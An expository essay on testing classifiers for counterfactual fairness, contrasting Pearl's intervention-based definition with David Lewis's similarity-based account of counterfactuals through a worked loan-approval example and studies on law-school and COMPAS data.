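# Counterfactual fairness without interventions: testing classifiers for discrimination with similarity-based counterfactuals

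## The question, and an example to test it on

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging whether an automated decision discriminates against the person it affects. A decision meets the criterion if it would have been the same had that person been of a different race or sex, for example. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the criterion its name and standard definition, which relies on a model of what causes what in people's lives. Outside auditors of a bank or an employer rarely have such a model. The question is whether they could instead use the philosopher David Lewis's older account of counterfactuals, which compares possible worlds by how similar they are.

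A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a person and returns a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, or a prediction, such as whether the person is likely to repay it. Most classifiers in use today come from machine learning, in which a program fits the rule to records of past cases. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the decision may not lawfully or fairly depend. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been true if something had been different. For example, "If she had been a man, the bank would have approved her loan" is a counterfactual whose antecedent, the "if" clause, concerns a protected attribute.

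Deleting the protected attribute from the description does not settle much, because other features can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about the attribute, as a postcode can about race. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, describes a bank whose algorithm learned from records without racial labels to predict repayment from a borrower's zip code. The bank disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers, although nobody there intended to. If the law banned the use of zip codes, the algorithm would find another feature that predicts repayment slightly less well.

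Lawyers and philosophers disagree about which correlated features count as proxies. On one strict account that Hellman discusses, a feature is a proxy only if it would stop predicting the outcome after controlling for the protected attribute. Zip code is not a proxy on this account, because it also tracks wealth and income. On other accounts, the answer depends on whether a history of discrimination led to the correlation, or on the decision-maker's intentions. The broad sense is enough for testing a classifier, because an auditor has to find out what information reaches the classifier before anyone can argue about which parts are objectionable.

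People who complain of discrimination usually make a counterfactual claim, such as that they would have got the job if they had been white. Such claims fit the principle of treating like cases alike, from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* derives a family of views about fair algorithms. They also isolate the role of the protected attribute. A refused applicant may have a low income and a short credit history and belong to a minority, and we can't tell from the refusal alone which of these mattered.

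Researchers can even create something close to the counterfactual in an experiment. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers pairs of fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, the same increase as eight extra years of experience. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the 2023 textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats most such experiments as tests of blindness, meaning whether the decision-maker uses the protected attribute directly. Both résumés in a pair listed the same residential neighbourhood, so an employer who rejected everyone from Black neighbourhoods would have passed the test.

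### The classifier's response and the person's counterpart

That employer would pass because the question "would the decision have been the same?" conflates a question about the classifier with one about the person.

The question about the classifier is how its output changes when somebody changes its input. Anyone who can query the classifier can answer this without a theory of race or of the labour market, by submitting an invented application, changing one field, submitting it again and comparing the results.

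The question about the person is what the rest of their application would have contained if they had belonged to another group. Race and sex affect schooling, jobs, pay and where people live, so the person might have come to the bank with a different income. Querying the classifier can't answer this question, because it only turns descriptions into decisions, and its outputs carry no information about how a person came to fit a description.

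Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, distinguish the two with a loan example. A non-white man of 27, married or divorced, with a gross annual income of 65,000, has a 60% chance of approval. Changing only "male" to "female" gives one new application. But gender affects job opportunities, partly through prejudice, so if this man had been a woman, the income would probably not have been 65,000. A person's counterpart is the profile that represents how that person would have been in the other group, and it can differ from the original in many fields. A bank could give the edited application the same 60% chance of approval but give the counterpart a much lower one.

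A full test therefore requires determining the counterpart's features before submitting them to the classifier. Nearly all the difficulty is in determining the features, because submitting them is trivial.

### Three criteria that avoid the counterpart

Several simpler criteria don't require any claim about how a person would have been if their protected attribute were different. One is fairness through unawareness, which holds when the decision procedure does not explicitly use the protected attribute. Its weakness is that other attributes can act as proxies for the protected one, which Kusner and colleagues illustrate with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and members of one race also tend to prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour doesn't use race, but it still charges members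 of that race more on average for a risk they do not pose.

Statistical parity holds when protected groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. If A is the protected attribute and Ŷ is the decision (1 if favourable), this means P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). An auditor can check this using only records of each person's group and decision. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) showed that parity can hold even when individuals are treated in blatantly unfair ways. For example, a firm can reach the required rate by accepting unqualified members of the protected group, possibly to make the group look bad. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) notes that a perfect predictor violates parity when the outcome differs between groups for unobjectionable reasons.

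Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed instead, holds when similar people get similar decisions. They let the classifier M assign each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and require for every two people x and y that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand and D how different their chances are. Everything depends on d. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, and they counted access to such a measure among the most challenging parts of their framework.

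Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and approves a white one with a higher income. The two may be different, in which case the bank has not been inconsistent. Or a lower income may be part of what it is to be Black in that society, as some philosophers hold, and then the two may be alike. Whoever defines the similarity measure d has to choose between these views. Kusner and colleagues noticed that this kind of similarity resembles the distances between worlds in the philosophy of counterfactuals, but individual fairness compares actual people with each other, while Lewis compared whole worlds.

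### A lender and one refused applicant

Chockler and Halpern (2021), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a regulator who must certify a bank's loan-approval system as fair or unfair. A simple invented case for that regulator is a lender that assigns each applicant a score X, approves when X is at least 60, and never reads the applicant's group. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 10, and the mean is 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The cut-off is one standard deviation above group 0's mean and equal to group 1's mean, so the lender approves about 16% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The lender refuses an applicant from group 0 who has a score of 52.

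The simpler criteria give conflicting results. The lender satisfies unawareness, since the group is not an input, but fails statistical parity by 34 percentage points. Whether it satisfies individual fairness depends on the measure of similarity. The lender treats similar applicants alike if similarity means having equal scores, but not if it means ranking equally high within their own groups. Any sharp cut-off also violates the inequality of Dwork and colleagues, because applicants with scores of 59.9 and 60.1 hardly differ, yet their chances of getting a loan are as far apart as possible.

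None of this answers the refused applicant, who wants to know about one decision. The question about the classifier is easy here, because it has no field for the group and a score of 52 leads to refusal whichever group the applicant belongs to. The question about the person is what the score would have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group. The applicant fell 8 points short, so adding the 10-point difference between the group means would lead to approval, but this assumes that the applicant's own score would have changed by that difference.

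The records are not enough to justify that step. Suppose that belonging to group 0 lowers every member's score by 10 points, because employers pay them less. Then the applicant would have scored 62 in group 1, and the lender would have approved the application. Suppose instead that the group has no influence on anyone's score, and the averages differ only because the lender advertises where the better-off members of group 1 live. Then the applicant would still have scored 52 and been refused. Both explanations are compatible with the same two bell curves, the same approval rates and the same classifier output for every input, so more records of the same kind would not show which is true.

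Even if the pay gap were the true explanation, people could disagree about whether the lender did anything wrong. Some might say that the employers were at fault and the lender only measured the result. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think a bank that acts on accurate data can itself wrong people by compounding an earlier injustice. So whether the lender discriminated against this applicant remains open. We lack facts about the counterpart, and even those facts might not settle the question.

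### Why a test without a causal graph would be useful

The usual way to choose between such histories is to draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. The standard definition of counterfactual fairness adds equations to the graph and uses an intervention to set the protected attribute to a new value, leaving all the other equations unchanged. An auditor who trusts the graph and equations can then calculate the counterpart.

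Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, show how much depends on that trust. In their example, a tax authority predicts fraud from income, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Bob, a local, has an income of 0.9. They assume that being local adds 0.2, so Bob's immigrant counterpart has an income of 0.7. Had they assumed that it adds nothing, the counterpart's income would also have been 0.9. That model has two variables, but with ten there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs without cycles.

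They also measured how much a disputed arrow can change the result. They generated 1,000 artificial people with a two-valued protected attribute and two other features, and trained classifiers on the two features alone. An algorithm then inferred causal graphs from repeated resamples of the data, under various background assumptions. For each graph they calculated what share of unfavourable decisions would turn favourable if the attribute changed from 0 to 1. For logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, the average share was 58% (95% interval 50% to 67%) when they assumed only that neither feature causes the protected attribute. With the same classifier and data, it was 0.4% (0% to 7%) when they ruled out an arrow from the attribute to one of the features. The interval is also narrower for the result that suggests no discrimination, so an audit can look precise because of an assumption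 that the other party rejects.

Causal audits are not always this fragile. On COMPAS, a set of Florida court records, Valério and colleagues assumed little more than that race, age and sex come causally before a person's criminal record. For white defendants whom the classifiers predicted not to reoffend, changing race to African-American reversed between 26% and 42% of the predictions, depending on the classifier, and each interval was less than five percentage points wide. On a census dataset, a similar assumption changed the result from an uncertain "no discrimination" to a confident finding of unfairness against women. Modest causal knowledge can evidently be enough for a firm conclusion, but somebody has to supply it, and a bank can contest the conclusion by challenging the causal assumption behind it.

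Even with a correct graph, the data often aren't enough to determine a single value for the counterfactual quantity, as Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Their method returns a range instead. They also note that most auditors can see a system's outputs but little of how it works. In the lending example, an auditor would have the scores, the groups, the decisions, and perhaps permission to submit test applications.

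Ceragioli and Primiero name Lewis's possible worlds and Judea Pearl's causal models as the two usual ways to assess counterfactuals. They choose causal models, as Kusner and colleagues did. An auditor who uses possible worlds instead must choose the refused applicant's counterpart by similarity. That requires a reason, not taken from a causal graph, to prefer a counterpart with a score of 52 to one with a score of 62, or the reverse.

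## Counterfactual fairness as defined by interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method that Kusner and colleagues use to calculate a person's counterpart from a causal model. Its answers are exact, but they depend on assumptions that an auditor can't check against the lender's records, even with unlimited records and a correct causal graph.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

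A structural causal model contains observed variables, such as an applicant's group and score, and background variables, which stand for everything else that affects them. No observed variable causes a background variable. Each observed variable Vᵢ has one equation,

Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ),

where paᵢ are the observed variables that directly affect Vᵢ (its parents) and Uᵢ are the background variables that do. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects gives the causal graph, which may not contain cycles. The model also needs a probability distribution over the background variables. Together with the equations, this determines how often each combination of observed values occurs.

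The do-operator represents an intervention. To apply do(A = a), we replace the equation for A with A = a and leave every other equation unchanged. This is different from selecting the people who already have A = a. If the lender's advertising alone explains the gap between the groups, people in group 1 still have an average score of 60, but setting someone's group to 1 doesn't change their score, because group doesn't appear in the score's equation. Kusner and colleagues treat intervening on race or sex as an idealisation, though some critics deny that such an intervention makes sense.

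Calculating what would have happened to one person takes three steps. Suppose the lender's applicants get their scores from

X = 50 + 10S + 10U,

where S is the applicant's group (the protected attribute, A in the general notation) and U is a background variable that has a standard normal distribution and is independent of S. Call this the shift model, because belonging to group 1 shifts everyone's score up by 10 points. For the applicant from group 0 with a score of 52, the steps are:

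1. Abduction infers the background from the facts. Since 52 = 50 + 10U, the applicant's U is 0.2.
2. Action replaces the equation for S with S = 1.
3. Prediction solves the altered model with the same U. The counterpart's score is 50 + 10 + 2 = 62, and the lender approves.

Here the facts determine U exactly. If the score depended on both ability and luck, many combinations of the two could produce a 52. Abduction would then give a probability distribution over backgrounds, and prediction would give a distribution over possible counterparts.

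### The definition

Let Ŷ be the classifier's output, and let Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) be the output after an intervention that sets the protected attribute to a′ while the background U stays as it was. Kusner and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair if, for all features x and every group a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. In words, take the people who actually have features x and belong to group a, and infer their backgrounds from those facts. Their chance of each decision must be the same whether we leave them in group a or move them to a′.

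The condition X = x describes the actual person's features, which may change once the intervention takes effect. Comparing two real applicants with equal scores therefore doesn't test for counterfactual fairness. In the shift model, an applicant from group 0 with a score of 62 has a U of 1.2, while an applicant from group 1 with the same score has a U of 0.2, so neither is the other's counterpart.

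The equation can be read at the level of the person, where each individual's decision must stay the same, or at the level of the profile, where only the proportions of decisions must stay the same among people who share x and a. Under the second reading, one person's gain could offset another's loss. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, questioned whether the definition concerns individuals at all.

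The two readings coincide for an ordinary classifier because its output is a function of its inputs, so everyone with the same profile gets the same actual decision. If that decision is a refusal, the left side of the equation gives refusal a probability of 1, so the right side must too. Everyone with that profile would then also have been refused in the other group (ignoring exceptions of probability zero), so there are no gains and losses to offset each other. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove the general version in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*.

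The readings differ only if the classifier adds its own randomness. A lender that decided each application by a coin toss might refuse someone and approve their counterpart, although both had the same chance of approval. Kusner and colleagues were unsure whether that would be unfair. One of them, Ricardo Silva, later dismissed such cases as practically useless in his 2024 paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

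A classifier can satisfy the definition by using only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, directly or through other features. An intervention on the attribute then leaves the classifier's inputs unchanged. But race and sex affect most of what a bank would want to know. Fawkes and Evans showed that in almost all models with discrete variables, a classifier that doesn't take the attribute as an input can satisfy the definition only this way. If the attribute affects every feature, such a classifier has to give everyone the same decision.

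A classifier that takes the attribute as input can use it to cancel the attribute's effects. In the shift model, X − 10S equals 50 + 10U, which doesn't depend on group. A lender that deducted 10 points from every group 1 score before applying its cut-off would be counterfactually fair, while the actual lender, which ignores group, is not. Kusner and colleagues found the same in a linear version of their red-car example, where adding race to the regression made the prediction fair.

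The definition also treats every effect of the attribute as objectionable, which not everyone will accept. Kusner and colleagues discuss a university that rejects women more often because women apply to more competitive courses. They suggest that this effect might be acceptable if women choose their courses freely. They offer a variant that holds the features on acceptable causal paths at their actual values. Under this variant, our lender would pass automatically if a court accepted the effect of group on scores, because the lender uses only the score.

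### The law-school model

Kusner and colleagues illustrated the definition with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. In their example, a school wants to predict an applicant's first-year grades from an entrance exam score (the LSAT) and an earlier grade-point average (GPA), without bias from race or sex. They believed that race and sex affected all three measures, so they could not use the LSAT score or GPA directly and tried two causal models instead.

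The first model assumes that an unobserved trait called knowledge affects a student's scores and first-year grade. Knowledge has a standard normal distribution and is independent of race and sex. GPA, for example, is a weighted sum of knowledge, race and sex, plus noise. Once the weights are fitted, the model estimates each student's knowledge from the student's scores, race and sex, and predicts the grade from knowledge alone.

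The second model, which does not refer to knowledge, splits each score into a part that race and sex predict and a remainder, and treats the remainder as the student's own. A student whose GPA is above the model's prediction for their race and sex gets credit for the difference.

The two counterfactually fair predictors were somewhat less accurate than the others. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.918 for the predictor that used the remainders and 0.929 for the one that used knowledge, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex.

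They then audited the two ordinary predictors by using the knowledge model to generate students with actual and altered race and sex. Both predictors' outputs changed with race, though less for the one that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model gave sex only a weak effect on the scores. The audit assumes that the knowledge model is true, so it could not have revealed that the model was false.

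Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, later ran both methods on the law-school data. The remainders are supposed to be independent of race and sex, but a test showed that the LSAT remainders clearly differed between groups (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). Inferred knowledge passed the same test. They also ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men by predicted grade. The order changed drastically between the two methods, so a school's choice of causal model could decide which of these men it admits.

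### Two models with the same graph and the same data

A model can pass every such test and still give the wrong counterpart. Suppose the scores come from this equation instead:

X = 50 + 10S + 10(1 − 2S)U.

The score is 50 + 10U in group 0, as before, and 60 − 10U in group 1, so a higher U raises scores in group 0 and lowers them in group 1. Perhaps U measures assertiveness, which employers reward in group 0 and punish in group 1. We call this the reversal model. A standard normal variable is symmetric around zero, so −U has the same distribution as U, and scores in group 1 are still normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 10.

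For the refused applicant, abduction again gives U = 0.2. But now the counterpart's score is 60 − 2 = 58, and the lender refuses.

| | Shift model | Reversal model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | S → X ← U | S → X ← U |
| Mean score, group 0 and group 1 | 50 and 60 | 50 and 60 |
| Approval rate, group 0 and group 1 | 16% and 50% | 16% and 50% |
| Score of the applicant's counterpart | 62 | 58 |
| Decision for the counterpart | Approve | Refuse |
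| Applicants whose decision would change | 34% | 66% |

The lender violates counterfactual fairness in both models, but the violation affects this applicant only in the shift model. If the people in group 0 whom the lender approved had been in group 1, the lender would still have approved all of them in the shift model but would have refused all of them in the reversal model.

Even an impossible experiment that assigned people to groups at random would not show which model is right, because both predict that membership of group 1 raises the average score by 10 points. The models differ in how one person's two possible scores relate to each other, and nobody ever observes both. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and regard whatever remains untested as conjecture.

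Suppose the scores a person would have in group 0 and in group 1 are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The shift model (ρ = 1) and the reversal model (ρ = −1) are the two extremes. For values of ρ in between, the score of our applicant's counterpart is normal with mean 60 + 2ρ and standard deviation 10√(1 − ρ²). The counterpart's chance of approval is 50% when ρ = 0 and only 66% when ρ = 0.9. So knowing that people would roughly keep their rank if they changed groups isn't enough to determine whether the counterpart would be approved. The shift model assumes that they would keep it exactly. So does matching by optimal transport, which pairs the groups' members so that scores change as little as possible overall.

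An auditor who applies the definition therefore has to supply three things:

- The causal graph, which says whether group affects the score at all. It separates both of these models from the advertising story, in which the counterpart's score is 52.
- The equations, which say how the same background turns into a score in each group. The two models differ only here.
- The distribution of the background variables, including whether it is the same in both groups. Without that, the 10-point gap between the groups might not be an effect of group. The distribution also provides the probabilities when the facts leave a person's background uncertain.

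The graph is enough to answer some questions. If group and background are independent, moving everyone from group 0 to group 1 raises the approval rate by 34 percentage points in both models. Plecko and Bareinboim proved that averages like this can be calculated from the data and a suitable graph. They also proved that the graph is generally not enough when the question is about people with a particular value of a feature that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. The refused applicant's question is of this kind because it is about someone with a score of 52.

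### Bounds instead of a single value

One response, called partial identification, is to report every answer that the data and the graph allow. Rho and colleagues take this approach. Their method first searches the data for causal graphs that fit the statistical dependencies and discards those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it draws thousands of combinations of equations and background distributions that fit the data, and calculates the counterfactual effect in each. It then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is feasible because the observed variables are discrete, so background variables with a limited number of states can represent every possibility. For four two-valued variables, 17 states are enough.

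They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The outcome was a high score, defined as above 5 out of 10. The intervals for age were wide. For a defendant under 30 with more than two prior offences, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by 3 to 37 percentage points if the charge was a misdemeanour, and by 1 to 25 points if it was a felony. For young defendants with fewer priors, the calculation did not converge. The direct effect of age, which excludes effects through the charge or the criminal record, had an interval from −24 to 0 points, so even the sign depends on which effect the auditor measures.

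The effect of race was exactly zero, so Rho and colleagues concluded that COMPAS satisfies Kusner and colleagues' definition with respect to race. Yet African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues attributed the whole gap, which they estimated at 23 to 28 points, to a "spurious" effect, meaning an association due to shared causes of race and the score.

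The effect was zero because the graph they assumed has no chain of arrows from race to the score, so an intervention on race can't change the score, whatever the records contain. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives the general rule that an effect is zero if it has no corresponding causal path. The result therefore shows that COMPAS is counterfactually fair if race affects neither the score nor any of its inputs. It is not evidence that race has no such effects.

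The graph that Rho and colleagues use for their COMPAS analysis is open to doubt. It has no arrow from race to a defendant's criminal record, although the diagram that introduces their method includes one because judges may be stricter with some defendants. Valério and colleagues, who assumed that race comes causally before the criminal record, did find a large effect of race in the same court data, although they audited their own classifiers, not the COMPAS score. Rho and colleagues warn that another search algorithm might have produced a different graph. They also argue that the spurious effect is unfair in its own right, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against African-Americans.

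Bounds avoid the false precision of a single number, but they can be too wide to be useful. If the auditor knows only the lender's graph and data, the probability that the lender would have approved the applicant's counterpart can be anything from 0 to 1.

### Does the definition amount to statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to statistical parity. That would be convenient, because an auditor can check statistical parity without a causal model. Their argument holds in one direction, since counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute.

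If a classifier is counterfactually fair, averaging the definition over everyone in group 0 shows that the group's actual approval rate equals the rate it would have if its members belonged to group 1. Since both groups have the same distribution of backgrounds, that second rate is also group 1's actual approval rate, so the two groups must have equal rates. The lender approves 16% of one group and 50% of the other, so the auditor can conclude that it isn't counterfactually fair in any model with independent backgrounds.

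The argument fails without independence. In the advertising story, every applicant would have had the same score in the other group, so the lender is counterfactually fair to all of them despite a 34-point gap in approval rates. The COMPAS result has the same structure.

Silva disputes the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any classifier that satisfies parity, call its output a latent variable u, and define a new classifier that returns u. Parity guarantees that u has the same distribution in every group, and changing the group while holding u fixed does not change the new classifier's output. The new classifier therefore formally satisfies counterfactual fairness.

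Silva objects that calling a number a background variable doesn't make it a cause of anything. The lender's output is a result of the applicant's score. Holding the output fixed assumes that the decision would have been the same, which is what the auditor wanted to find out. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model, and say their result covers cases where we can choose the model. I think this concedes the point that matters for an audit, since the applicant is asking what would have happened in the world as it is.

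Silva's counterexample uses the family of models described above, in which the correlation ρ can't be determined from records. The classifier subtracts the mean of the applicant's group from the score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result has the same distribution in both groups, so the classifier satisfies parity for any ρ, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ.

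Suppose our lender adopts this method and approves everyone whose standardised score is at least zero, which is half of each group. The applicant with a score of 52 has a standardised score of 0.2 and now gets the loan. In the shift model, the counterpart's 62 also becomes 0.2, and the new rule is counterfactually fair. In the reversal model, the counterpart's 58 becomes −0.2, so the counterpart is refused. Every other applicant would also get the opposite decision in the other group, even though the lender achieves perfect parity in approval rates.

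Fawkes and Evans calculated how much parity limits the share of people whose yes-or-no decision would stay the same if their group were changed. If a classifier approves a proportion q of both groups, that share can be anything from |1 − 2q| to 1. At an approval rate of 50%, the range is 0 to 1, so parity provides no information about the share.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take a more qualified position. They show that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to a group metric, and that the causal graph determines which one:

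- Statistical parity is the right test when the attribute distorts the recorded outcome. For example, race might affect whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one.
- Equalised odds, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions among people with the same actual outcome, is the right test when the attribute and the outcome both affect who gets into the data. This could happen if sicker and richer patients are more likely to have lab tests.
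- Calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of actual outcomes in each group, is the right test when the attribute and the other features affect who gets into the data. An example is a bank whose customers choose it partly because of their finances and their group.

They tested this on census income data with an artificial protected attribute, introducing each kind of bias in turn. Each time, their counterfactually fair classifier satisfied the metric matching that bias to within half a percentage point and missed the other two by 8 to 82 points.

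The equivalences rest on strong assumptions. The attribute must not share a cause with any other variable, and the attribute and the outcome must not affect each other. The graph must also be "faithful", meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. Silva's classifier violates faithfulness because it subtracts the group mean to cancel the effect of group on the score, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

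Faithfulness is hardest to defend when a company has trained its classifier to satisfy parity, because that training favors classifiers in which the attribute's effects cancel. Plecko and Bareinboim found that in almost all linear models, the most accurate linear predictor that satisfies parity has direct, indirect and spurious effects that add up to zero but aren't all zero. A lender that knows the auditor will check parity can therefore pass without becoming counterfactually fair, and an auditor who wants to rely on a group metric still needs a causal graph to choose the right metric.

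## How Lewis judges counterfactuals by similarity between worlds

Lewis's account of counterfactuals uses possible worlds, not causal graphs. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. To find out whether the lender would have approved the refused applicant if the applicant had belonged to group 1, we look at worlds where that is true but that otherwise differ from ours as little as possible.

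### The truth condition

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, counts "if A were the case, C would be the case" as true when some world where A and C are both true is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. The counterfactual is also trivially true if there is no possible world where A is true. So anyone who thinks the applicant could not possibly have belonged to group 1 has to accept both that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had belonged to group 1 and that it would have refused the loan in that case.

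The comparison must order all worlds by their similarity to ours, with ties allowed. The order must be transitive, meaning that if one world is at least as similar to ours as a second, and the second is at least as similar as a third, then the first is at least as similar as the third. Lewis adds a condition called centering, which says that every world is more similar to itself than any other world is. So when A is actually true, the closest A-world is our own, and the counterfactual is true exactly when C is true. For example, if someone is in group 1, the decision they would have received in group 1 is the one they did receive.

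Adding to the antecedent can reverse the answer, because it can take us to different worlds. Lewis gives an example in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*: if I had shirked my duty, no harm would have followed, but if you had shirked yours as well, harm would have followed. In the lender example, "If the applicant had been in group 1 and had still scored 52, the lender would have refused" is true as long as the closest worlds keep the lender's cut-off. But the applicant asked what would have happened in group 1, without adding that the score would have been the same.

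### One closest world, several or none

Robert Stalnaker published a similar account in 1968. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2025) summarises it as saying that the counterfactual is true when C is true at the single A-world most similar to ours. The assumption that there is only one such world is called uniqueness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* lists it separately from centering.

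Lewis rejected the assumption that there is always a single closest world. His example was Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. Among worlds where they are compatriots, the closest one where both are French may tie with the closest one where both are Italian. On Lewis's account, "if they had been compatriots, they would have been French" and "if they had been compatriots, they would have been Italian" are then both false, although either might have been the case. On Stalnaker's original account, one of the two has to be true. Stalnaker later allowed an arbitrary choice among tied worlds and counted a counterfactual as true only if it holds on every choice, which leaves both of these indeterminate.

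Suppose two worlds tie as most similar to the refused applicant's actual case, one with a score of 62 and the other with a score of 52. On Lewis's account, it is false that the lender would have approved the loan, so the applicant can't prove the complaint. It is also false that the lender would have refused it, so the lender can't prove that the decision would have stayed the same. The outcome of an audit would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof.

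Lewis also doubted that there is always a closest world. Among worlds where he is over 7 feet tall, one where he is 7 feet and half an inch is closer to ours than one where he is 7 feet and 1 inch, one where he is 7 feet and a third of an inch is closer still, and so on without end. This is why his condition compares pairs of worlds instead of referring to the closest one.

Hájek argues that the example creates a problem for Lewis. On Lewis's account, "if I were over 7 feet tall, I would be less than 7 feet and 1/n inches" is true for every n. Together, these consequents imply that the height can't exceed 7 feet, which contradicts the antecedent. Hájek concludes that Lewis should assume that closest worlds exist. The condition is then simpler and requires C to be true at all the A-worlds most similar to ours. This version is enough for the lending example.

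### Nixon's button and the ranking of 1979

None of this settles what makes one world more similar to ours than another. The philosopher Kit Fine showed in 1975 that everyday similarity gives wrong answers. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he pressed it and the mechanism failed is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so everyday similarity implies that nothing much would have happened.

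Lewis replied that a different kind of similarity governs counterfactuals, and he tried to discover it from cases where we already know the answer. He assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the button works perfectly, and compared four worlds where Nixon presses it:

- In the holocaust world, everything matches our world exactly until just before the press. Then a tiny violation of our laws, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, makes him press the button. Events then follow the laws, and the missiles launch.
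- In the lawful world, nothing ever violates our laws. Under determinism, this world has to differ from ours at every moment, including in the remote past.
- In the glitch world, a second tiny violation stops the signal. Life goes on much as it did here, but never exactly, because Nixon has left fingerprints and remembers what he did.
- In the cover-up world, many different violations stop the signal and erase every trace of the press, so that the future matches ours exactly.

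The holocaust world has to be the closest if Fine's counterfactual is to be true. Lewis therefore proposed these priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give approximate match of particular facts little or no weight, however much people care about those facts.

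The lawful world ranks lower in similarity because it avoids one small violation but lacks an exact match throughout the past. The glitch world has an extra violation and gains only an approximate match, and the cover-up world needs a large violation.

Lewis didn't build the direction of time into the ranking. He thought the past stays fixed under it because events leave so many traces that, while one small violation of the laws of nature is enough to make a world depart from ours, many are needed to bring it back. Elga (2001) disputes this in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, arguing from the physics of irreversible processes that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis fails to make the past independent of the present.

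An auditor could use a similarity ranking derived from known counterfactuals, even though deriving it that way may look circular. The auditor could calibrate the ranking on undisputed cases, such as Nixon's, and then apply it to a disputed loan, provided the loan is the kind of case for which the ranking was designed.

### The refused applicant's closest worlds

Suppose the shift model, X = 50 + 10S + 10U, is true and the applicant's background U is 0.2. There are at least three ways to put the applicant in group 1.

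| World | Background U | Score | Decision | Difference from our world, apart from group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed score | 0.2 | 62 | Approve | The score is higher |
| Broken equation | 0.2 | 52 | Refuse | This applicant is an exception to the score equation |
| Changed background | −0.8 | 52 | Refuse | The applicant's background is less favourable |

If closeness means matching the features in the application, the score is 52 in the closest worlds and the lender refuses. If it means keeping the laws and the background factors, the score is 62 in the closest world and the lender approves. Lewis's truth condition is compatible with both answers because it defines truth relative to an ordering of worlds but doesn't specify which ordering to use.

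The 1979 ranking does distinguish between them. The score equation isn't a law of nature, but it summarises what happens when employers act in accordance with such laws. Once a small violation has put the applicant in group 1, the score will be 62 unless a second violation interferes. Keeping the score at 52 would, like stopping Nixon's signal, add a violation for the sake of approximate match. Changing the background instead would give up exact match, at least for the parts of the background that were already in place. The closest world is therefore the one with a score of 62.

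But we reached this answer by assuming the shift model. The same reasoning gives a score of 58 and a refusal in the reversal model, and a score of 52 if the lender's advertising explains the gap between the groups. Under the ranking, events run their course after the change of group, so an auditor still has to know what would happen.

The timing of the change is also a difficulty. Lewis developed the ranking for antecedents about a particular time, and "if the applicant had belonged to group 1" doesn't specify one. The second priority pushes the change as late as possible, because a later change leaves more of history intact. Hájek considers this priority untenable. In his example, he did not click his fingers at any time last year. On Lewis's ranking, if he had clicked them at some time during the year, he would have done so at the last possible moment, midnight on New Year's Eve.

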